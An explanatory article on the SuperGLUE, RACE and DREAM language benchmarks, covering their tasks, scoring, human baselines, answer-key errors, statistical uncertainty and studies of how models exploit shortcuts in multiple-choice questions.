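# The limits of SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM as measures of general language ability

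## What are SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM, and what do they ask a model to do?

SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM are English-language tests of how well computer systems understand text. Researchers published them between 2017 and 2019, and developers of language models (programs that learn the patterns of a language from large amounts of text) later reported scores on them as evidence of language understanding. Critics argue that a high score is weaker evidence of broad language ability than it seems. But researchers have also found that scores on many such tests rise and fall together, so even a narrow test may indicate how well a model would do on the others.

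SuperGLUE, RACE and DREAM are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same questions and their scores are comparable. RACE and DREAM use only multiple-choice reading comprehension. The system receives a text, a question about it and a short list of answers, and has to pick the right one. Test writers call the wrong answers distractors. SuperGLUE is a task suite, which combines several benchmarks, in this case eight, and averages the results into one number.

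Developers of that period first trained a model on a very large amount of ordinary text (pretraining) and then on solved examples of one task (fine-tuning). Each benchmark therefore includes a training set as well as test items. RACE has 87,866 training questions and DREAM has 6,116, while the tasks in SuperGLUE have between 250 and about 101,000 training examples each. A score after fine-tuning shows how well a model can learn a task from examples, which is not quite the same as how well it does the task without that training.

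### Why SuperGLUE replaced GLUE

SuperGLUE was developed from an earlier suite, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from nine existing English datasets whose items are single sentences or pairs of sentences. A model had to decide, for instance, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a line from a film review was favourable, whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing, or whether one sentence followed from another. A public leaderboard ranked systems by their GLUE score, the average over the nine tasks.

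Scores rose fast, from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in late May 2019. To find out how much room was left for improvement, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured people on the same test in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then had five workers label each of 500 test items per task, or 145 for the smallest task. Taking the majority vote as the human answer gave an average score of 87.1. Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, with good reason, since their workers were not experts and had seen 20 examples per task, while a model might have had several hundred thousand.

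By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4 on GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded in *SuperGLUE* that GLUE could no longer measure progress. They did not claim that machines now understood English, and noted that models still fell far below people on a separate diagnostic set. For the new suite they kept GLUE's design and its two hardest tasks, and invited researchers to propose others. They dropped candidates on which BERT, a pretrained model that Google had released in 2018, already came close to people. The wide gap between BERT and people on the new suite was therefore partly due to how the tasks were chosen.

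### The eight SuperGLUE tasks

The examples that follow come from the sample items that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues print in the SuperGLUE paper, one for each task.

In BoolQ the model answers a yes/no question about a short passage. People typed the questions into Google, and the passages come from Wikipedia. One passage describes Barq's root beer and mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The question is whether Barq's is a Pepsi product, and the answer is no.

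MultiRC also asks questions about a passage, but several of the listed answers may be right, and the model is not told how many. In the sample story, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One of them is ill, but all five come. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and three of the five candidate answers are true: "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) designed the dataset so that no question could be answered from a single sentence of the passage. They had workers try to answer each question from one sentence at a time and removed the questions that a majority judged answerable that way.

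In ReCoRD, the model reads a news article and then a further sentence with one name blanked out, and has to fill the blank with a name from the article. In one example, the article reports Puerto Rico's vote for statehood, and the sentence is about people who can truthfully say they did not vote for "them" when discussing the [blank] presidency. The missing name is "US".

In two tasks, the model must judge whether one statement follows from another, a relation called textual entailment. RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) has two labels, entailment and no entailment. Its sample text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the model must judge the statement that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right label is no entailment because the text does not mention an accident, even though he did have one.

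In CB, the CommitmentBank, each text contains a clause embedded in a larger sentence, and the model must judge whether the writer or speaker is committed to the truth of that clause. In one example, two people are discussing child care at work, and one asks the other whether they are setting a trend. The model must decide whether it follows that they are setting a trend. The label is "unknown", because asking a question doesn't commit the speaker to an answer.

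COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) tests everyday cause and effect. Given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the model chooses between two possible causes, "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut".

In the remaining two tasks, the model has to interpret a single word in context. In WiC (Word-in-Context), it sees the same word in two contexts and decides whether the meaning is the same in both. For example, "board" has different meanings in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows." In WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, the model works out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, and Pete put them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." "He" refers to Mark, but the grammar would also allow Pete, so one has to know that the person who should have been more truthful is the one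 who lied.

In all these tasks, the model assigns a label, selects options or picks a name, and never writes a sentence of its own. The BERT baseline needed little beyond BERT itself to produce these answers. For most of the tasks with two texts, Wang and colleagues joined the texts into one string, fed it to BERT and trained a simple classifier on the output. For COPA, they paired the premise with each alternative, had the model score each pair, and chose the alternative with the higher score.

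### How the scores become one number

Five tasks use plain accuracy, the percentage of items right. The other three have two measures each, and here the F1 score comes in. F1 combines precision P (of the answers a system marked as correct, the share that really were) with recall R (of the answers that really were correct, the share the system marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

MultiRC uses an F1 score, calculated over all the answer options in the test together, and exact match, which counts a question as solved only if the system judged every option correctly. ReCoRD also uses exact match and an F1 score, but its F1 score gives credit for partial overlap between the chosen name and the right one. CB uses accuracy and the average of the F1 scores for its three labels.

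The overall score is the average of the eight task scores, weighted equally. If a task has two measures, its score is their average. The table shows this calculation for the published results for BERT and for people.

| Task | BERT, published | BERT, task score | People, published | People, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.40 | 89.0 | 89.00 |
| CB (F1 / accuracy) | 75.7 / 83.6 | 79.65 | 95.8 / 98.9 | 97.35 |
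| COPA | 70.6 | 70.60 | 100.0 | 100.00 |
| MultiRC (F1 / exact match) | 70.0 / 24.0 | 47.00 | 81.8 / 51.9 | 66.85 |
| ReCoRD (F1 / exact match) | 72.0 / 71.3 | 71.65 | 91.7 / 91.3 | 91.50 |
| RTE | 71.6 | 71.60 | 93.6 | 93.60 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.50 | 80.0 | 80.00 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 64.30 | 100.0 | 100.00 |
| Sum | | 551.70 | | 718.30 |
| Sum divided by 8 | | 68.96 | | 89.79 |

Rounded, BERT scores 69.0 and people 89.8. A second version of BERT, with extra training on related datasets, reached 71.5.

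A program that always gives the most frequent answer, without reading anything, scores 47.1 on SuperGLUE, so BERT's 69.0 is about 22 points above a score that requires no understanding. On WSC, BERT scored 64.3, slightly below the program's 65.1.

Equal weighting also gives each item in a small test set more influence on the overall score. The WSC test set has 146 items and the ReCoRD test set about 10,000, so one WSC item affects the score roughly as much as seventy ReCoRD items. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues say they chose equal weights because they lacked a fair criterion for weighting the tasks.

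People average 95.2 on six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Lower scores on MultiRC and WiC bring their overall average down to 89.8, but those scores have more to do with how the tasks measure performance than with any trouble people have in reading.

The human score on MultiRC is low because exact match requires judging every answer option for a question correctly. Khashabi and colleagues report an average of 5.44 options per question. If a careful reader judges each option correctly 89 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about 0.89 to the power 5.44, or 53 percent, close to the 51.9 percent that people scored. Some of the options also invite disagreement. One question on the University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* page, about what children learn from games and sports, has eleven options, including "Learn to work together" and "only learns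 working together".

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) took its sentences from the usage examples in dictionaries and similar resources, and counted two uses of a word as the same meaning if the resource listed them under the same sense. The four annotators who supplied the human score never saw those senses, so they had to guess how a lexicographer would divide a word's meanings. They scored 79, 79, 80 and 82 percent. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados note that access to the definitions would have raised the human score substantially. That score, 80.0, is also an average of individuals, whereas the human scores for BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC come from majority votes of five workers, which cancel out many individual mistakes.

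A system that scored 90 on every SuperGLUE task would beat the human average of 89.8 but still trail people on five of the eight tasks, so the average shouldn't be read as the level of human ability.

### RACE: school examinations

RACE predates both suites. For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected English exams for Chinese middle-school and high-school students, aged 12 to 18, from three public websites. They started with 137,918 passages and removed duplicates, questions without exactly four options, and anything that depended on a picture or table. That left 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, and passages average about 320 words.

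One passage is set in an English village at a time when people had to pay for the letters they received. Alice Brown looks at an envelope, hands it back to the mailman and says she does not have enough money. A gentleman pays for her. She then explains that she did not need the letter because her fiancé had arranged to put signs on the envelope, a cross to say that he was well and a circle to say that he had found work. The model must choose why she handed the letter back from four options: she did not know whose letter it was, she had no money for the postage, she did not want to open it, or she already knew what was in it. The last is correct. The option about money is a good distractor because it repeats what Alice says, and only the later part of the story shows that her words were an excuse.

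Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers answer and classify 500 RACE questions. They estimated that 15.8 percent need only word matching, where the question repeats a stretch of the passage, and 19.2 percent paraphrase a single sentence. Another 33.4 percent require an inference from one sentence, and 25.8 percent require combining several. The last 5.8 percent have no clear answer. The most common kinds of reasoning question include working out details, grasping the whole story, choosing the best summary and judging an author's attitude. Some need outside knowledge, mostly simple arithmetic, such as working out that a park open from 8 am to 5 pm is open for nine hours.

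The two reasoning classes together make up 59.2 percent of RACE, compared with 20.5 percent of SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. Different teams labelled the two datasets, so a small difference would mean little, but this one is large. Within RACE, word matching is enough to answer 29.4 percent of the middle-school questions but only 11.3 percent of the high-school ones.

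The first systems did poorly. Random guessing scores 24.9 percent. A simple program scored 32.2 percent by choosing the option that, together with the question, shared the most words with a stretch of the passage, with rarer words counting for more. The best neural network, the Gated-Attention Reader, reached 44.1 percent, against an estimated ceiling of 94.5.

### DREAM: conversations from examinations

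*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to dialogue. It contains 6,444 dialogues and 10,197 questions from English exams for Chinese learners aged 12 to 22, including the national college entrance exam. Some of the material originally tested listening, but DREAM presents all of it as text. Every question has three options. Where the original had more, the researchers deleted wrong ones at random.

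In one dialogue, a woman says that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and a man replies that his birthday is in two days. The reader must choose the date of his birthday from 25, 26 and 27 December. Today is the 24th, so the answer is the 26th, but a reader who counts two days from Christmas will choose the 27th. The reader also has to know the date of Christmas, which neither speaker mentions. Sun and colleagues consider this typical of conversation, where people leave the obvious unsaid.

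Two annotators classified a quarter of the development and test questions. Of these, 11.7 percent need only a match with one sentence, and 88.3 percent need some form of reasoning. The reasoning subcategories overlap: 72.5 percent of questions count as logic, 33.7 percent as commonsense, 12.1 percent as summary and 4.4 percent as arithmetic. Sun and colleagues count a question as logic whenever it draws on more than one sentence and is not a summary question, so the label covers much that a logician would not call logic. Overall, 84.6 percent of the questions depend on more than one sentence.

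The paper's best result was 59.5 percent accuracy, compared with 33.4 percent for random guessing. It came from a majority vote among four models, and the best single model reached 57.4 percent. Most of the gain over older methods came from pretraining. The single model started from GPT, an OpenAI language model trained on thousands of books. When Sun and colleagues started the model from random values instead, its accuracy on the development questions fell from 57.6 to 36.2 percent.

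The scores of 44.1 on RACE and 59.5 on DREAM do not show that DREAM is the easier test. The RACE result dates from before pretrained models of this kind, and random guessing scores higher on DREAM because its questions have three options rather than four. The Gated-Attention Reader, which was tested on both, beat chance by 19 points on RACE but by only 8 on DREAM, where it scored 41.3. Some of that difference must come from training data, since RACE has about fourteen times as many training questions.

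### What the tests were meant to measure

Of these benchmarks, the GLUE and SuperGLUE suites make the broadest claims. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues start from the observation that human understanding of language is "general, flexible, and robust", whereas most systems of the time did one job and struggled with unfamiliar text. The SuperGLUE paper describes its suite as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" toward general-purpose language understanding technology for English. It never says that a given score amounts to understanding.

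A mix of tasks can be evidence of general ability because a trick that works on one task has only a small effect on the average score. More important, several SuperGLUE tasks have so few training examples (250 for CB and 400 for COPA) that a model can hardly learn them from scratch, and has to use knowledge it acquired elsewhere to do well. GLUE was designed with the expectation that scarce data would make systems that learn each task only from its own data uncompetitive. Early results supported this expectation. BERT beat a baseline that merely averages word representations by about 25 points on SuperGLUE, and it gained on nearly every task.

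SuperGLUE's rules, however, do not require one model to do all eight tasks, and for the baseline Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each. The 69.0 is therefore an average over eight fine-tuned models. It supports the claim that pretrained BERT adapts well to many tasks of this type.

Lai and colleagues built RACE from examinations because they saw two problems with existing datasets. The answer was usually a name or phrase copied from the passage, so a program could often find it by matching words. Many of the datasets were also full of errors, having been produced by crowdworkers or automatic procedures. Teachers write examination questions to find out whether a student has understood, and they can phrase the options in any words they like. Their passages include news, stories, advertisements, biography and philosophy. Marking is objective and the same for people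 and machines. For these reasons, Lai and colleagues called RACE "a relatively accurate indicator" of a system's ability to comprehend text. Sun and colleagues gave similar reasons for DREAM, which they intended as a test of in-depth understanding of dialogue with many turns and several speakers. However, the average dialogue in DREAM has two speakers and fewer than five turns.

This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the same things make a question hard for students and for machines. Results in the RACE paper give a reason to doubt that. Crowdworkers did best on word-matching questions and worst on those that need reasoning, as the classification would predict. But the Stanford Attentive Reader, a neural network that scored 43.3 percent overall, did no better on word matching than on reasoning. Lai and colleagues found this surprising, and suggested that the network had been trained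 on more reasoning questions and could not easily tell similar options apart, such as the names of four colours.

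## What did it show when models overtook the human scores?

A model first passed the human average on SuperGLUE less than two years after the suite appeared. On RACE, models passed the crowdworkers' score in 2019. On DREAM, the record set in 2020 was still almost four points below the human score. Some researchers took scores above the human ones to mean that machines now read better than people. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on who the people were, which questions they answered and how reliable the answer keys are.

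### How the scores rose

The BERT baseline on SuperGLUE was 69.0. According to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a review of this kind of model, Facebook's RoBERTa scored 84.6 less than three months later. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but improves the training. Within another three months Google's T5 reached 88.9, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced it, describes as nearly matching the human score of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa then passed the human score. According to *DeBERTa* (2020), a single model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and by 6 January 2021 an ensemble (several models that answer jointly) led the leaderboard with 90.3.

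Mostly the same models raised the scores on RACE and DREAM. The table lists single fine-tuned models in order of release. Its RACE and DREAM figures come from *ALBERT* (2019) and from the results collected in *DUMA* (Zhu, Zhao and Li, 2020) and *Multi-task Learning with Multi-head Attention for Multi-choice Reading Comprehension* (Wan, 2020).

| System | SuperGLUE | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
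| BERT (2018) | 69.0 | 72.0 | 66.8 |
| XLNet (2019) | – | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 84.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| ALBERT (2019) | – | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| T5 (2019) | 88.9 | 87.1 | – |
| DeBERTa (2020) | 89.9 | – | – |
| People | 89.8 | 73.3 | 95.5 |
| Estimated ceiling | – | 94.5 | 98.6 |

Ensembles and extra training added a few points. An ensemble of Megatron-BERT, a much larger relative of BERT, reached 90.9 on RACE. Wan reached 91.8 on DREAM by training one model on RACE and DREAM together, up from 88.6 for the same design trained on DREAM alone.

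*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 21st on the RACE leaderboard. The leading systems for natural language understanding (NLU) had also become hard to tell apart. The top five on SuperGLUE all scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on its WiC task. This clustering, called saturation, set in on WiC while the systems were still below the human score of 80.0.

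### Who the people were on RACE and DREAM

The human score on RACE comes from the same 500 questions that Lai and colleagues had crowdworkers classify, half from middle-school exams and half from high-school exams. Two workers answered each question, for $0.70 or $1.00 per passage of five questions. They got 85.1 percent of the middle-school questions right and 69.4 percent of the high-school ones. In the overall score of 73.3 percent, the high-school questions count about three times as much as the middle-school ones, which is close to their ratio in the dataset.

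Lai and colleagues did not regard 73.3 as the limit of human ability, because they could not be sure that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully. They therefore went through the questions themselves and set the ceiling at 94.5 percent, the share that were unambiguous and had a correct answer. This is the score a perfect reader would get after losing every faulty question, not a score anyone achieved on RACE.

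Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, measured RACE's ceiling and human accuracy again and got different figures for both. They showed RACE questions to crowdworkers, three per question, and all three judged 18.3 percent of the questions to have no single correct answer. From these data they put the ceiling at 88.8 percent, which can be higher than the remaining 81.7 percent because a reader may still pick the official answer to a faulty question. Readers they tested in a laboratory scored 84.7 percent on RACE and 95.3 percent on new questions that Berzak and colleagues had written under stricter rules, so the lower figure for RACE probably has more to do with its questions than with careless readers.

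There are thus four yardsticks for the same result, Megatron-BERT's 90.9.

| Yardstick for RACE | Accuracy | Megatron-BERT's 90.9 is |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Lai and colleagues) | 73.3 | 17.6 points above |
| Laboratory readers (Berzak and colleagues) | 84.7 | 6.2 points above |
| Ceiling from crowdworkers' judgements (Berzak and colleagues) | 88.8 | 2.1 points above |
| Ceiling from the creators' own check (Lai and colleagues) | 94.5 | 3.6 points below |

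This model scored far above people but had not reached the ceiling. Berzak and colleagues think gains above the ceiling are unlikely to mean much, because a model can make them only by agreeing with the answer key on questions where careful readers see no single right answer.

Sun and colleagues got DREAM's human score of 95.5 by having two annotators answer a quarter of the test questions, about 510, and averaging their accuracy. The annotators also checked which questions were valid, which gave the ceiling of 98.6. RACE and DREAM both consist of English exams for Chinese students, yet people appear to be 22 points better at DREAM. DREAM's shorter texts and smaller number of answer options, one fewer than in RACE, must explain some of that gap. But the readers were also very different, since RACE used crowdworkers on piece rates and DREAM used two annotators working on a research project.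 RACE accuracy rose by 11 points when the readers sat in a laboratory. If RACE's human score had been measured the way DREAM's was, the models of 2019 might well have fallen short of it.

### What went into SuperGLUE's 89.8

On 29 December 2020, DeBERTa's average score on SuperGLUE was less than a tenth of a point above the human average. The model beat people on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD but trailed them on the other five tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task.

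DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE because of one task, MultiRC, where it scored 75.95 and people scored 66.85. Exact-match scoring lowers the human result on that task. On the other seven tasks, people average 93.1 and DeBERTa averages 91.9.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argued that the arithmetic mean was the problem. They recalculated the May 2021 leaderboard with the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) and the harmonic mean, both of which penalise weak results more. People moved from third place to first, with a geometric mean of 88.7 against 87.6 for the DeBERTa ensemble. However, the order changed because Shavrina and Malykh also included two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. People lead by 89.4 to 88.3 even on the arithmetic mean when these sets are included, and the ensemble leads by 89.9 to 89.1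 even on the geometric mean when they are left out. The recalculation is therefore weak evidence about which mean is right, but it shows that the choice of tasks can decide who comes first.

The most thorough criticism of the human scores is the audit by Declerck and colleagues, which found that people and systems had answered different sets of questions on most tasks. Systems answer the whole test set. People answered all of it for MultiRC, ReCoRD and WSC, but only 100 items each for BoolQ (3 percent of the test), CB and COPA, 300 for WiC and 500 for RTE.

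The conditions also differed. For the four tasks they measured themselves, Wang and colleagues gave crowdworkers up to 30 practice items with the right answers, kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker, and paid an average of $23.75 an hour. The RTE workers received about $17 an hour and ReCoRD's 2,257 crowdworkers about $3.60, while the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Most tasks used majority votes to calculate the human score, but WiC used the average of individual scores.

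Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain why people trail the systems on ReCoRD, but nobody has tested this. Pay cannot be the whole explanation for low human scores, because workers earned the same $23.75 on BoolQ and COPA but scored 89 on BoolQ and 100 on COPA.

These weaknesses matter less for the original purpose of the human scores. Wang and colleagues collected them to show that there was still room to improve on BERT. An estimate of human ability that is too low can still show this, because models that trail even a low estimate certainly have room to improve. Researchers later used the same scores to judge whether models had surpassed people, which requires an estimate that is not too low.

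### Errors in the answer keys

Some items have an official answer that a careful reader would reject. One MultiRC question asks what factors cause changes in the motion of a moving object. The answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Any competent reader would give the two phrases the same answer and so fail the question under exact match. Another MultiRC question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died. The article gives his age as 81, but the key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true and "81" as false.

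Declerck and colleagues found similar cases in other tasks. In one BoolQ example, the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes, even though the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

Some of their examples are less clear. In one CB item, a speaker says of an author's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" The answer key marks the claim that there has been a movie as false. Declerck and colleagues would call it undecided, since the speaker is only unsure. But CB items are about what a speaker is committed to, and people who say "I don't think they have" usually mean they believe they haven't. Two sensible readers could go on disagreeing about this item, because the dispute is over how to interpret ordinary English.

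WiC has many such cases. At a 2022 conference in Copenhagen, Declerck and colleagues gave 25 participants six WiC items. Most participants disagreed with the answer key on three of them. For example, 18 thought that "picture" had the same meaning in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself or his world", but the answer key marks the meanings as different. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole task, but they help explain why both people and the best systems reach only about 80 percent.

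In *EMBRACE*, Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked 3,424 questions from RACE's high-school test set and found only 200 with no flaw in the passage, question or options. The flaws they counted include missing spaces and punctuation errors. About 39 percent of the questions have no flaw that the researchers class as severe, and even the severe class includes misspelt words that most readers would hardly notice. Overlapping options are more relevant to the score, because more than one option may then be defensible. They occur in 283 questions, or about 8 percent, which is between the 5.5 percent of faulty questions that Lai and colleagues' ceiling implies and the 18.3 percent that Berzak and colleagues found.

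Errors in the answer key lower everyone's score, but they make the comparison between people and models unfair if they follow a pattern. A fine-tuned model has seen training items labelled by the same procedure and can learn that pattern, whereas a person who has seen 30 examples will mostly answer by the meaning. There is some evidence of this from GLUE. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five of their annotators agreed, the comparison shifted in people's favour by more than three points on average. Declerck and colleagues point out that on some tasks, systems scored lower on these clear items than on the full test.

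### How small a difference the tests can detect

WSC has 146 test items, so each is worth 0.68 percentage points. Vega v2 and ST-MoE-32B, two of the top five systems in the 2023 audit, scored 98.6 and 96.6 on it, a difference of three questions (144 correct answers against 141).

The standard error indicates how much a score would vary if the test makers had happened to draw a different sample of similar questions. For a share p of right answers on n questions it is

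SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 146, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points at p = 0.966 and 1.0 at p = 0.986. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.5² + 1.0²), or about 1.8 points. The observed difference is 2.1 points, which would not be unusual between two equally good systems.

Since both systems answered the same questions, one can also compare them on just the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. In the case most favourable to Vega v2, ST-MoE-32B missed the two questions that Vega v2 missed and three others. If two equally good systems differed on three questions, one of them would get all three right one time in four.

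SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally, so this uncertainty carries into the overall score. Answering one more WSC question correctly raises the average by almost 0.09 points, about as much as DeBERTa's lead over the human score in December 2020.

The human scores are even less certain. On BoolQ, people answered 89 of 100 questions correctly, a score with a standard error of 3.1 points, which alone adds 0.4 points of uncertainty to the human average of 89.8. Sampling error can also make people look better than they are. They answered all 100 COPA questions correctly, but if their true error rate were 3 percent, they would still get a perfect score on 100 questions about one time in twenty. So Vega v2's score of 99.4 on COPA is not good evidence that people are ahead there.

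Some score differences are not noise, and a large test can still rank systems when a small one no longer can. BoolQ has 3,245 test questions, and ST-MoE-32B's lead of 1.9 points over Vega v2 amounts to about 62 of them, or nearly three standard errors. On DREAM, the 3.7-point difference between people and Wan's model is more than three standard errors.

### One score, up to eight models

Like BERT's 69.0, a score of 90 on SuperGLUE may come from eight separate models, one for each task, or from eight ensembles of models. Wang and colleagues do not require these models to share any parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) or even to start from the same pretrained model. They contrast this with DecaNLP, an earlier suite that forbids parameters specific to one task. Developers may also use almost any other data.

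DeBERTa scores much lower on SuperGLUE when it has not been fine-tuned on the tasks. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that a version with 1.4 billion parameters, given the questions as prompts, averaged 65.4 with no worked example and 68.4 with one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than a hundred times as large, scored 68.9 with one example. Fine-tuned DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher than either model did with one example. Pretraining gave DeBERTa much of the ability that SuperGLUE measures, but roughly the last 20 points came from training on the tasks themselves.

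Early results for ChatGPT, the best-known language system of early 2023, follow the same pattern. Declerck and colleagues cite zero-shot scores from two other studies: 86.8 on BoolQ, 89.3 on CB, 85.2 on RTE, 64.6 on WiC and 58.0 on COPA. The top fine-tuned systems scored about 99 on COPA, where guessing gives 50. Given ChatGPT's other scores, a badly worded prompt or a mistake in reading off its answers is at least as plausible an explanation for the COPA result as an inability to tell likely causes from unlikely ones. Either way, a SuperGLUE ranking would have put ChatGPT far below DeBERTa, even though ChatGPT could, among other things, write essays and hold conversations, which no fine-tuned DeBERTa could do.

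None of the scores above comes from a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old, and its score of 58.0 is not an upper limit for current models. COPA would not be much use for ranking leading models now, since by 2023 the best systems already answered more than 99% of its questions correctly.

### What the rising scores did measure

The case for the tests is strongest when models are compared with one another rather than with humans. The average SuperGLUE score rose by 21 points from BERT to DeBERTa, far more than sampling error could produce. On WSC, BERT did slightly worse than a program that always gives the same answer, while DeBERTa got 140 of the 146 questions right, about 46 more than BERT. Faulty answer keys cannot explain a rise of that size, because the keys stayed the same.

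The three tests also rank the models similarly. In the table of score histories, the scores in every column rise from top to bottom, although the tests have different formats and creators. RACE and DREAM resemble each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but SuperGLUE shares little with either. SuperGLUE also keeps its test labels private and limits each team to six submissions a month, which makes it harder to raise a score by trial and error. Some of the improvement may still come from shortcuts or from test items in the training data, which a ranking alone cannot rule out.

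Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence for superhuman performance, but that without properly matched tests one cannot claim that people are still better either. They recommend that benchmark creators train and pay their human participants properly, document who they were, and publish individual answers so that others can recalculate the human score. These changes would not have affected the order of the models. RoBERTa's lead of more than 15 points over BERT on SuperGLUE does not depend on how well a crowdworker did on 100 questions.

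## Can a model pick the right answer without understanding the text?

A model can answer many RACE questions without seeing the passage. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a model on only the questions and options. It scored 57.3 percent on an enlarged version of RACE, where guessing gives 25 percent. The same kind of model scored 85.0 percent when it also had the passages. Part of a good RACE score therefore comes from something other than reading the passages.

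A shortcut is any way to reach the right answer without using the ability an item is meant to test. A model can rely on wording when only the right option repeats words from the passage or when that option differs in style from the rest. It can also use general knowledge to rule out options. In a RACE question about the name of Mina's sister, the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David, and anyone familiar with English names can rule out David before reading the story. A model may also have memorized the answer if the question and its answer were in its training data.

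Researchers use input ablation to test whether wording or knowledge alone is enough to answer an item. They remove or scramble part of the input and see whether a model still answers correctly. To check for memorization, they instead search the training data for the test items.

### What BERT learned from incomplete questions

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on damaged versions of RACE and DREAM. In some versions they deleted the passages, the questions or both, and in others they shuffled the words. They then tested each model on complete items.

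| What BERT had in training | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete items | 75.6 | 64.7 | 62.8 |
| Passage words in random order | 63.2 | 56.6 | 46.8 |
| No passage | 48.1 | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| No question | 57.7 | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| Options only | 41.9 | 45.3 | 41.5 |
| (Random guessing) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

Trained without the passages, BERT scored 51.5 percent on the high-school part of RACE, two thirds of the way from chance to its normal score. Without the questions, it scored 62.2 percent on DREAM, compared with its normal 62.8. DREAM has about 2,000 test questions, so a difference of 0.6 points is well within sampling error.

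The test items still had their passages, so the 51.5 percent shows how much of the task BERT could learn from training examples that would teach a person nothing about reading, not how well it does without the passage. Berzak and colleagues ran a stricter test, removing the passage from both training and test items. Their model, RoBERTa, scored 47.1 percent on RACE without the passage, 40.0 percent with only the answer options, and 82.9 percent with the passage, question and options.

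A high score without the question is weaker evidence than a high score without the passage that a model can answer without understanding the text. A model given only a dialogue and three options can look for the option that is true of the dialogue, which takes some reading. Without the questions, RoBERTa scored 68.8 percent on OneStopQA, which Berzak and colleagues wrote under stricter rules, and 60.8 percent on RACE. It probably scored higher on OneStopQA because the passages there always state or directly imply the right answer.

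In a second experiment, Si and colleagues changed only the test data. They scrambled the words of the question and its wrong options and added the result to the end of the passage. In one of their examples, from another dataset, a woman wakes at seven, and the added string is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" The string is meaningless, but it contains the 9 from the wrong option, "9:00 am". BERT's accuracy fell from 64.7 to 34.5 percent on high-school RACE and from 62.8 to 42.0 percent on DREAM. The model had evidently relied a good deal on words that an option shares with the passage.

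One result from Si and colleagues contradicts their conclusion that BERT cannot detect correct word order. When they added the right answer to the end of every wrong option in DREAM, BERT's accuracy fell to 47.9 percent. When they also scrambled those lengthened options, accuracy rose to 76.1 percent, well above the normal score. Scrambling can only have helped if BERT responded to the difference between a normal English sentence and a scrambled one.

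### Cues in the options

RoBERTa scored 15 points above chance on RACE when given only the options, so the right options must differ from the wrong ones in some regular way. Length explains only a small part of this, because always choosing the longest option gives 29 percent accuracy. Zyrianova and colleagues, who list "answerable without reading" among the severe faults of a question, note that sometimes three options are of one type and the fourth is of another, which could be another cue. They also found that the evidence for option A tends to come early in the passage and the evidence for option D late. A trained model could use this pattern to decide where to look, though it doesn't favour either answer.

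Careful question writers can remove some of these cues. For OneStopQA, Berzak and colleagues gave every question the same four kinds of option: the right answer, a misunderstanding of the lines that contain it, a statement that draws on other lines, and a plausible statement with no support in the passage. They kept the options similar in length and marked for revision any question that more than 60 percent of trial readers guessed correctly before seeing the text. Without the passage, RoBERTa scored 37.2 percent, ten points lower than on RACE but still above chance.

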